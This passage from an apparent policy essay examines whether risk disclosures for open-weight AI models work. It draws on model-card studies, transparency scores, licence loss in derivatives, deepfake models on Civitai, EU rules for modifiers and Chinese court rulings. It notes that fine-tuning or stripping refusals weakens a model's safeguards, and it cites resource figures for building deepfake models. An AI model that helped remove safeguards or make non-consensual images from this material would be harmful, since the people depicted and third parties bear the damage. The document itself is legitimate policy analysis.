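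Readers of disclosures need access to the facts and some way to act on them. Hospital data were so hard to obtain that almost 15 years passed before anyone rechecked the Los Angeles restaurant result. Open-weight models are easier to check than restaurants, because outsiders can test the model itself. It is less certain that readers could act on what they find. A regulator needs legal power to respond, which neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 provides. An insurer reads carefully when it might have to pay for the harm, so a rule that exempts releasers from liability in exchange for disclosure gives their insurers much less reason to do so, even though the rule relies on such readers.

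### What the more successful disclosures had in common

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared 18 disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. Fung, Graham and Weil still think disclosure can work if it is accurate, keeps ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes and serves the needs of ordinary citizens. Their Transparency Policy Project adds that the information has to become part of decisions that readers and companies already make, and that a lack of real choice is a common obstacle. Ho and colleagues note that the book used the Los Angeles grades as its model case. The book's conditions for success remain plausible, but its evidence that meeting them improves health is now much weaker.

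The hygiene card meets most of these conditions. It is one letter in a standard format, and the diners who might get ill see it at the door, when they can still eat somewhere else. A public inspector decides the grade, so the restaurant can't word it favourably. A software licence has almost none of these features. It is long, the seller writes it, and it covers remote events that few buyers think about when they click.

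Making disclosure mandatory probably matters too. When Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to have their hygiene grades posted online, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016, *Incomplete Disclosure*).

Even a good disclosure format can fail if companies change their behaviour just to get a better grade. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the lesson of the restaurant cards doesn't apply everywhere. With a report card for health insurers, one customer might want low prices and another the best care, so a single grade would mean different things to each. Insurers might also change their behaviour to suit the criteria, even if the criteria were wrong for their customers. Something similar happened with published ratings of heart surgery. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found the ratings left society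 worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

AI models are more like health insurance than restaurants because different users need different facts about the same model. A single letter grade would serve neither a hospital nor a games studio well.

### How far this carries over to software developers

Expertise alone doesn't make people read disclosures. In a small survey of 144 computer security professionals in Britain, the United States and the European Union, fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. But "always" is a demanding standard, and they were answering as ordinary website visitors, with far less at stake than a firm choosing the model for its main product.

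Of the findings from other fields, those about understanding apply least to open model weights. Patients struggle with medical risks partly because the vocabulary is new to them, whereas an engineer will usually know what an error rate is. An integrator also chooses a model on behalf of thousands of customers, so a day spent reading its documents is very little time per customer. It can run its own tests on anything doubtful. For a shopper buying a $40 program, this work would take more effort than the purchase justifies.

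Information overload is a closer parallel, because a developer who builds a product from dozens of software components, each with its own documents, has the same problem as a consumer with too many privacy notices. Switching can also be harder for the developer. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can go to another restaurant, while a firm that learns of a flaw after building on a model for a year may have to rebuild its product. Disclosure will therefore help developers who are still choosing a model more than those who have already chosen one.

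Whether developers read a disclosure probably depends more on motive than on training. They have good reason to read about faults that would break their product or get them sued, and much less reason to read about dangers to strangers. The reading rate for software licences is therefore a poor guide to how a medical software firm will treat a warning about doses, though it may be quite a good guide to how a hobbyist will treat a warning about cyberattacks.

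## What model documentation says and whether anyone relies on it

A developer looking for an open-weight model's risks usually starts with its model card, which appears on the same Hugging Face page as the model files. Exempting publishers from liability in return for disclosure makes sense only if the card contains a useful and accurate warning, the warning survives when other people alter and republish the model, and somebody acts on it. Researchers have often surveyed what cards contain but have done little to study whether anyone acts on them.

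### The original model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages with nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers would report results separately for each group, since a good average can hide poor performance for some groups, such as darker-skinned women.

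*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) says that foreseen risks and the steps taken against them belong under "ethical considerations". Unsuitable uses go under "intended use", in a part that Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

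"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model does a single job, so its developer can easily describe which uses fall outside it, but a general language model has no such boundary. The sample warning is also meant for people who might misuse a model by mistake, and it would not deter anyone who wants to cause harm. The format therefore suits a hospital looking for dosing errors better than the danger in the clinic example.

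Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would read its card and be able to use the information "to pursue remedies". Under the RISE Act, publishing a model card would instead help a developer defeat some of those people's claims. A later paper, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), reports a concern that cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

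### How many cards mention risks

In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted about 75,000 models, and 43% of them had a model card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) searched all 32,111 cards and found that 74.3% had a section on training but only 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of the cards had a limitations section. Most of those sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not meant for production use.

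*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 model cards from July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those used the same text as an original set of 2,672 cards.

More recent counts are higher for popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Documentation for 288 models contained terms related to information security, and documentation for 256 contained terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

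Less popular models seem to have much weaker documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. On average, it filled in only 19.5% of the model-card fields, which include limitations and ethical considerations. This was the lowest score of the five categories it checked. The tool looks for information it can convert into a standard format, so a person reading the cards might find more.

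The 17% and 75% figures don't show a trend, because Liang and colleagues looked for a limitations section in every card on the site, whereas Chae and colleagues looked for safety information in the cards of 500 well-known models. The gap between technical and safety information is more consistent. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered uses outside its scope.

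Word counts also don't show whether a warning is useful or just a formality. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a statement that the model may generate harmful content. These sections don't explain how the developer tested the model, which failures the tests found, or what kind of attack breaks the safeguards.

Specific warnings are easier to act on than general ones. Suppose one card states that a model "may produce inaccurate medical information", and another states that the model confused micrograms with milligrams in 3 of 400 test prescriptions for children. A medical software firm can respond to the second card by adding a separate dose calculator, but the first gives it nothing specific to fix. The first card might still meet the RISE Act's industry-peers standard.

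### American and Chinese releases compared

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model, whether in the model card or elsewhere. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The table shows the share of indicators that two American and two Chinese open-weight models met in four areas.

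| Model | Company | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Safeguards for downstream users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM (US) | 75% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | Meta (US) | 50% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba (China) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The two American companies differ from each other at least as much as from the Chinese ones. Meta disclosed no more about Llama 4's risks than DeepSeek did about R1's, although it gave downstream users much more help with safeguards. Chae and colleagues also found that documentation depends heavily on the company, with many more safety terms in cards from Meta and Google than in those for Qwen. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so a developer could read both without learning that the policy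 exists.

All four were their companies' flagship models in May 2025, and newer releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may have better or worse documentation. The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the site of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

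The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test became harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet

Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, whereas publishing its risks could increase a company's liability and make lawsuits more likely.

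If that's right, it is a serious argument for an exemption, because companies might publish much more if their warnings couldn't be used against them in court. Another hint that legal incentives matter is that all 13 companies in the index publish their terms of use, which Wan and colleagues note can help a developer defend itself in court.

But Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and liability can't account for most of the variation in their data. IBM met every risk indicator without immunity, while Meta, based in the same country, met a fifth of them. Wan and colleagues attribute differences this large mainly to the companies' choices.

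Customers may also push companies to disclose more. The three companies with the highest overall scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on documentation before they buy. A company that gives away its weights faces less of this pressure, so a legal requirement to publish, like the one in Illinois, might have more effect on open releases.

### Whether the risk statements are accurate

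A company can score high on the index by publishing information, whether or not it is correct. Outsiders have trouble checking that information. IBM was the only company to publish a risk evaluation that others could reproduce. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders cannot rule out that a model did well on a test partly because the answers were in its training data.

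Sometimes a warning is missing because nobody knew about the danger. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of commercial face-recognition systems, whose errors became known only after the systems were in use and the people affected reported them. One of those people was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face the systems did not detect. Developers of general-purpose models are even less likely to anticipate every problem, because users keep finding new tasks for the models.

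Other omissions are harder to excuse. RiskRAG, Rao and colleagues' tool, drafts a model's risk section using the cards of similar models and reports of real incidents. They checked its output for ten heavily downloaded models and found that most of the risks it listed were relevant but missing from the original cards. The card for Google's flan-t5-large, for example, mentioned biased training data and harmful or explicit output, but not misinformation, malicious use or unsupported languages.

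The developers of flan-t5-large could have learned about many such problems from other models' cards. A law that exempts releasers who disclose every "known" risk would have to specify whether a risk counts as known when the releaser could have learned of it this way.

Even a correct test result applies only to the version the releaser tested. None of the nine sections in the original format covers how a model behaves after fine-tuning. Suppose the company in the clinic example had accurately reported that its model refused 98% of requests for attack code. That figure would have been true of the published files but not of the altered copy the intruder used. Published results could also be wrong for the model that the hospital fine-tunes on its discharge letters. Requiring releasers to test altered copies before release would make the card more informative, though no releaser could test every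 possible alteration.

A developer and an outside tester can also reach different results without either being dishonest. The developer may test its hosted service with input filters on, while the outsider tests the weights alone. The outsider's result is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to download the model.

Government testers can supply details that a general disclaimer leaves out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did so for GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute, for Kimi K3. A security team could plan around such findings. But government testers examine only a few prominent models, and nobody seems to have compared a large sample of developers' risk statements with outside results. Without that comparison, no one can say how often the statements are wrong.

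### Whether warnings travel with the model

Many people never use the releaser's original files. They download a derivative model or use an application someone else built. Whether they see the original warning depends on the people who made that model or application.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A third of the models had no model card. Cards for models descended from another model tended to be shorter than the parent's card and more likely to use a template or automatically generated text.

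Even when a warning is copied to a modified model, it may no longer be true. A copied risk section is probably still useful if someone only converted the model to a smaller file format, but a copied statement that the model refuses harmful requests is false once someone has stripped out the refusals. The 96% of risk sections that Rao and colleagues identified as copies could include both kinds, which the count doesn't separate.

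Licences are easier to trace than warnings because software can recognise their standard wording. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched public code on GitHub for applications that used any of 9,112 popular models, then compared each model's licence with the application's. In 35.5% of these pairs, the application's developer had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Some licences written specifically for AI models restrict how people may use the models, for example by banning military use. When a model had such a licence, the application had the same type in only 0.4% of pairs.

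Carelessness probably explains much of this. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype tool that could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, so most of the developers could have chosen a compatible licence.

Lost licence terms are only indirect evidence about warnings, because a licence and a risk section are separate texts. A developer might heed every warning on the model card and still put the wrong licence on the application, or copy the licence file correctly without opening the card. The applications in the study also name the model in their code, so their developers could still look up the original page.

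Still, the study gives little reason to expect warnings to survive better than licence terms. Restrictive licence terms often disappear even though they are supposed to bind the people who reuse a model, and developers usually have no comparable duty to pass on a warning. The person at the end of the chain is also the least able to recover a lost warning. A receptionist who uses a clinic's booking assistant, for example, may not even know which model it runs on.

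Most popular models have few restrictions. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models had an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. These licences grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force.

### Whether developers act on what they read

Download figures give little sign that developers choose models for the quality of their safety information. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads had almost no relationship with the number of safety and governance terms in the documentation (R² was below 0.01, meaning less than 1% of the variation was explained). This weakens the informed-minority argument, which depends on releasers losing users when they warn poorly.

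The comparison is a weak test, though, because price, size and ability probably drive most downloads, and a frank warning might attract some users while putting off others. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people read the documentation, because a program can fetch a model's files by name without anyone visiting the page.

*Learning From the Best* examined which documentation features are associated with popularity. The most important ones helped people understand what a model is, try it out, trace it to related work or code, and cite it. None of the study's 31 features separately covered risk text, so it could not show whether such text makes a difference to popularity.

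Liang and colleagues came closer to an experiment. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them, averaging about 600 words. They uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the control group. In the second, of 16 models, they rose by 29%, while the control group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving.

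Even the 29% increase would show only that more detailed cards attract users. The new cards covered many subjects besides risk, so instructions for running a model could have raised downloads even if everyone skipped the warnings. The team also did not track what people did with the models after downloading them.

Rao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of risk sections. They asked 38 AI developers, along with designers and media professionals, to choose between two models for a task such as describing photographs or subtitling broadcasts. Participants first chose using short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, saw risk sections for both models, and could change their choice. For the photograph task, the incident was a system labelling a Black couple as "gorillas".

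After reading the risk sections from the ordinary model cards, 76% of the developers switched to the other model, compared with 82% after reading RiskRAG's more detailed reports, a difference of about two people. Developers also became less confident in their choices after reading either kind of report.

A switching rate of 76% is high, but it's hard to know what caused it. The story about the incident could have persuaded people on its own, and the study had no group that read the story without a risk section. The researchers also showed participants the warnings and invited them to reconsider, which rarely happens at work. Participants could switch without having to rebuild a product or explain a delay to a customer.

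The switches would not necessarily have prevented any harm either, because Rao and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, so that neither was the right answer. Both tasks involved faults that would embarrass the developer's employer, which developers already have a reason to care about. The study does not show how they would respond to a warning that a model could help someone attack a stranger's network.

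In an earlier study, the same team asked 50 AI developers to rate risk sections from 1 to 5. Sections from ordinary model cards averaged 3.75 for being easy to understand but only 3.08 for offering clear ways to reduce the risks. These sections came from two cards that the team had picked because they covered risks relatively well. Developers may therefore understand a typical warning without knowing what to do about it.

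Nobody seems to have measured whether reading a risk section changes what a developer deploys. There are no good figures on how many developers open a model's card before using it, or how many publishers of derivatives check the warnings they copy. Some of the research on documentation concerns the people who write it. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), for example, interviewed generative AI developers about how they document their models and decide what to disclose.

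A better experiment would be fairly simple to design. Hugging Face could show some visitors a card with specific test results and others the same card with a general disclaimer. Six months later, researchers could ask the integrators among them which model they had deployed and what precautions they had added. The results would miss people who run models privately or download them without opening the page, and people who misuse models would be unlikely to answer truthfully. But legislators estimating how much harm a disclosure prevents would no longer have to guess what share of well-meaning developers read it and what share then act on it.

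## What each downstream party can do with a disclosed risk

Even if everyone who receives a risk disclosure reads and understands it, they can prevent only the harm within their reach, which is the share s in the earlier formula. A firm that builds products on a model can often prevent a lot of harm by acting on a warning, but someone harmed by a stranger using the same model can usually do nothing with it. The stranger may also find the warning useful for causing harm.

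### Hosting platforms

A site that stores model files can refuse an upload, label it, limit who may download it, remove it later or ban the uploader. To do this sensibly, the site has to know what a file is for and which model it came from. Most of this has to come from the uploader, because the releaser's model card describes only the original model.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models on Hugging Face and Civitai that produce realistic images of real people. Civitai is popular with people who adapt image models. Uploaders there usually named such a model after the person it depicts, so the site could have found it without any warning from the original releaser.

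The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 versions of two families of open image models. Deepfake models made up 18% of the versions on Civitai (1,884 of 10,191) and 4% of those on Hugging Face (197 of 5,158). At the time, Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned suggestive images of real people but did not clearly ban the models that make them. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain some of the gap, though the comparison is rough because the researchers counted only one type of derivative on Civitai.

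Civitai was more effective where it actively enforced a rule. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the platform designed to produce photorealistic images of minors.

One person working full time at five minutes per model would need more than 75 years to check the 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face study described earlier. A site can find harmful models much faster by starting with tags, complaints and repeat offenders. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the deepfake models. But no site can check or remove copies that people have already downloaded or that they share privately.

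### Why a warning may not fit a derivative

When the hospital from earlier sections fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, every example shows the model complying rather than refusing. The same weights produce both the letters and the refusals, so an adjustment that improves the letters can also weaken the refusals. The training doesn't measure refusals, so it doesn't correct this weakening.

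*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that found this effect with harmless, commonly used datasets. It occurred both in open models and in models that customers could fine-tune only through the developer's service.

A warning that "fine-tuning may weaken safeguards" would at least give the hospital a reason to check, but a test would be more useful. If the releaser published 500 requests that the model should refuse, along with the original model's results, the hospital could run the same test on its own version. If the original refused 490 and the hospital's version refused 430, the hospital could add examples of proper refusals to its training data and try again, or put a filter in front of the model. This might take an engineer a few days. The hospital would still miss any danger that the 500 requests didn't cover.

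Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that anyone who keeps the base model can rerun on it the prompt that led to a harmful answer and see whether the fault predates the modification. This is an advantage of open weights, because the hospital has its own copy of the model and can always run the check.

For a related reason, corrections often fail to reach people who use derivatives. If the releaser publishes a repaired version, the hospital's derivative still has the flaw, because the hospital started from the old weights. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, test it and publish the result, and then everyone who uses the derivative has to switch. If half of derivative publishers do this work and half of their users switch, about a quarter of all derivative users get the repair. A derivative of a derivative requires another round of this work.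 Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can therefore cause failures in many products at once.

### A firm building a customer service tool

An integrator is in the best position to use a disclosure. Take a firm that is building a tool to answer customers' questions for an appliance retailer. According to the model card, the model invents facts in 8% of its answers about warranties and 1% of its answers about anything else. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

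Without the card, the firm might test the model on 500 typical questions. If a tenth of them concern warranties, it would find about four invented answers on warranties and four or five on other subjects, and could easily miss that the model invents answers more often on warranties. With the card, it can test 500 warranty questions and find about 40 invented answers.

Suppose the tool will receive 5,000 warranty questions a month. That means 400 invented answers, and if each causes $30 of loss on average, the total is $12,000 a month. The firm has several ways to reduce it:

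- It can send every warranty question to human staff, at $2 a question or $10,000 a month.
- It can spend $20,000 on making the tool consult the retailer's warranty documents before it answers. If this cuts the error rate to 2%, the monthly loss falls to $3,000.
- It can choose another model. One with an error rate of 3% on warranties would lower the loss to $4,500.

The disclosure is valuable here because the firm learns of the risk in time to act on it. The firm's incentives may still be too weak, because some customers will believe a false statement that their warranty has expired and never complain. If errors cost society $12,000 a month but the firm and the retailer bear only a third of that, or $4,000, they won't pay $10,000 for human staff to prevent them.

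Other failures start with the integrator. One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is a maintenance assistant that puts workers in danger by consulting outdated documents, which no model card could have warned of. They therefore want the developer to test the base model in general conditions, and whoever adapts it to test the result in the setting where people will use it. They argue that the developer generally shouldn't be liable for risks that come only from that setting, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations. This protection is much narrower than an exemption for everything a developer discloses.

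EU law already provides for some of this information to reach integrators, since the AI Act's open-source exemption depends partly on published usage information. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), this information must cover at least the model's capabilities, limitations, and types of input and output, though a general statement that the model can make mistakes might satisfy the requirement on limitations.

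### Professionals and ordinary users

A doctor who uses an AI tool needs to know which model it runs on and how often it gets the task wrong. The doctor can then check its output against a reference or stop using it for that task. The main drawback of checking is the time it takes. If a tool saves four minutes on a prescription and a proper check takes three, the doctor saves only one minute, and under pressure some doctors will skip the check. Doctors also usually can't retest or alter a model inside a product that someone else built. The RISE Act assumes that professionals can take responsibility for their tools. That is reasonable for errors a trained person would notice, such as an absurd dose, but less so for a plausible error in a summary of a 200-page medical history, which the doctor could catch only by reading the history.

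An ordinary user knows less and usually sees only what the integrator puts on the screen. EU law now requires providers to design new chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, but people can't tell from that alone which answers to doubt.

General reminders can still carry legal weight. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China found an AI provider not liable for a statement its model had invented (a "hallucination"). According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court noted that the provider had used common industry methods to improve accuracy and had reminded users that answers might be wrong. The provider ran its own closed model and could show every user the reminder, whereas a releaser of open weights can only ask integrators to show it.

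### A person depicted in sexual images

Suppose someone downloads an open image model and fine-tunes it on 20 photographs of a teacher from her social media. He uses the fine-tuned model to make sexual images of her and sends them to her colleagues. The model card included an accurate, plain-language warning that people could adapt the model for this purpose.

The teacher had no reason to read the card, and she wouldn't have learned from it that this man was about to use the model against her. She could have removed every photograph she had posted of herself, though this would have disrupted her ordinary life, and friends and employers post photographs too. Afterwards she can ask websites to remove the images, go to the police or sue the man, but the card doesn't help with any of that. It might help her in a lawsuit against the releaser, as evidence that the company foresaw the harm, but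 not if the company were exempt from liability in return for disclosing the risk.

Hawkins and colleagues show how easy deepfake models are to make and find. Tutorials and model descriptions suggested that 20 images, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could be enough to make one. Most of the models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and about the end of 2024, or roughly 430 times each on average. Of the 2,083 deepfake models they examined across both sites, 96% depicted women. Some people tagged as celebrities were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

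These figures count models and downloads, not sexual images. The researchers chose not to generate images, so they couldn't measure how many of the models produce sexual ones. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude", but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. The count also omits models that people made and kept at home, like the one in the teacher's case.

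The EU has responded with a ban. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if it is meant for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or if it lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Deployers may not use a system for that purpose either. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban may not cover someone who uploads only weights, because it applies to AI systems and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system. Still, unlike a disclosure rule, it puts the duty on people who could prevent the harm.

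### People who intend harm

An attacker may learn from a risk disclosure which model is most capable and which safeguards are weakest. The same details that help a security team prepare can therefore help an attacker choose a model. Skilled attackers gain less from this information because they can download several models and compare them. It is more useful to people who wouldn't otherwise know where to start.

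Releasers can reduce the risk that a disclosure helps attackers by publishing the type of danger, its severity and the test result, and giving the details only to government testers and affected security teams. A hospital doesn't need to see how someone made a model produce an attack to decide against using it for writing code. SB 3444 would have allowed unexplained redactions, so readers couldn't have told whether a redaction hid a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one.

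Software companies often keep a flaw secret until they have released a fix. This works less well for open weights, because attackers can keep using the old version after the fix comes out.

| Recipient | What they need to know | What they can do | What it costs | What remains beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | What each file is for and where it came from | Refuse, label, restrict or remove it; ban the uploader | Staff and tools to review uploads | Downloaded copies, other sites and private sharing |
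| Fine-tuner | Which safeguards are fragile, and how the original did on which tests | Retest, retrain, add a filter, write a new card | Days of work, repeated for each new version | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Integrator | Error rates by subject | Test, restrict the product, choose another model | Little before building, a lot afterwards | Undisclosed flaws; what others do with the model |
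| Licensed professional | How often the tool gets this task wrong | Check the output or avoid the task | Time, perhaps most of what the tool saves | Retesting or altering the model; errors that look right |
| Ordinary user | Which answers to doubt, at the moment of use | Check elsewhere | A few minutes each time | Spotting a convincing error |
| Bystander | Who will use a model against them, which no model card can tell them | Almost nothing beforehand; complain or sue afterwards | Time, distress and legal fees | Preventing the harm |
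| Person who intends harm | Nothing | Use the disclosure to pick a model | Nothing | Does not want to prevent the harm |

### Putting duties on people who modify models

If the releaser can't control a derivative, the law could put duties on whoever made it. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating the people who modify models, requiring the original developers to guard against risky modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

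Rules for original developers are easier to enforce because there are fewer developers and they have more money. But many of the duties, such as watching how customers fine-tune a model and cutting off those who abuse it, would depend on the developer still hosting the model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures would be impractical for open models. Rules for everyone who modifies a model are harder to enforce because there are thousands of modifiers, many with no compliance staff. Some would give up, and others would ignore the rules.

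Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and with rules for original developers, and regulate modifiers later if they can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. The rule they sketch would cover only people who modify a regulated model. Those who knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe that their changes could create unacceptable risks, would have to register and show either that the risk was not unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

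Under this proposal, one suggested sign that a modification poses unacceptable risk is an explicit warning from the original developer about that kind of modification. If the developer warned that training on certain data could make the model dangerous, a company that trained on that data anyway couldn't easily plead ignorance. The warning would add a duty for the company, which can act on it, and need not remove any of the developer's duties.

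The proposal would cover the stranger who removed the refusals in the clinic case, at least if the original model was subject to regulation, but a regulator would still have to find him. Williams and colleagues also note that verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Requiring such proof before acting could delay regulators for a long time.

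### The European threshold

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exempt nearly everyone who modifies a general-purpose model from being treated as the provider of a new one. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

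The computing used to modify a model is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become. If a model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴ to reach the threshold. Research that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. For this model, that would be less than 6 × 10²² operations, or less than a thirtieth of the threshold. Yet most of the improvement techniques in the same research raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Removing safeguards can also take little computing.

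In its summary of the guidelines, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the act differently. Even a modifier who meets the criterion has to document only the modification, unless the original model carries systemic risk.

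Below the threshold, there may be nobody who has to update the documentation. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick notes that fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks, and reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible for compliance. That provider may not know the derivative exists. Orrick sees an exception where the modifier markets the model under its own name.

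A separate rule may cover some modifiers regardless of how much computing power they use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that modifiers may become the provider of a high-risk system if their changes produce one. A firm that turns a general model into a tool for ranking job applicants is a likely example, though the duties for such uses don't apply until December 2027. The rule would probably not cover a derivative that someone posted online with its refusals removed.

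Hacker and Holweg would add to the computing test an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks. Anyone who exceeded the combined threshold would also count as a manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive. Another proposal, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, discusses measuring how far a modified model's answers and capabilities differ from the original's. Either approach could catch a dangerous change that takes little computing power. The hospital would have the extra burden of testing its model to learn whether the rules applied, but it ought to run much the same test anyway.

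### The Ultraman ruling

A Chinese court has held a platform responsible for image models that its users adapted. The platform let users train LoRA add-ons to open-source models, share them and generate pictures with them. Some users trained add-ons on images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and a company with rights to the character sued the platform for copyright infringement.

In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement. It ordered the platform to delete the infringing images and models and pay RMB 30,000 (about $4,200), a tenth of what the claimant had asked for. A higher court upheld the judgment in December.

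According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that the platform should have noticed the Ultraman models because the character is famous and the platform had promoted them on its home page. The court also found that infringement was easy to foresee because the add-ons reproduced the character reliably. It also considered that the platform earned money from memberships and said in its terms that it would not review user uploads. The court rejected the platform's argument that a safe harbour protected it as a mere intermediary. After the lawsuit began, the platform blocked some of the content and started checking uploads, which convinced the court that it could have done so earlier.

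Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* emphasises that the platform had adapted an open model for particular uses and profited from the results. On this reasoning, a site that only stores files might owe less care. The claimant did not sue the base model's developer, and the judgment does not settle what that developer would owe.

A Shanghai court reached a different result in November 2025, in a case about a character called Medusa. It held the user who had trained the model liable and cleared the platform. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*, the platform had intellectual property terms in its user agreements and a complaint mechanism for rights holders to report infringing content, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. The written terms were therefore only one of the factors in its favour.

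Both cases concern copyright in fictional characters. The same approach would suit a site that promotes deepfake models of famous actresses, because the site can tell from the names what the models are for. It would work less well for the teacher, whom no moderator would recognise. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent from the uploader before they host a model of a real person. The site then wouldn't need to know who the person was.

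## What liability could and could not achieve against a releaser

The claimant in the Ultraman case sued the platform but not the developer of the base model. The patient in the clinic example would probably sue the original developer, because it is the only solvent party with a known address. In the United States, the patient could sue for negligence or under product liability law, but open release makes several steps of either claim harder.

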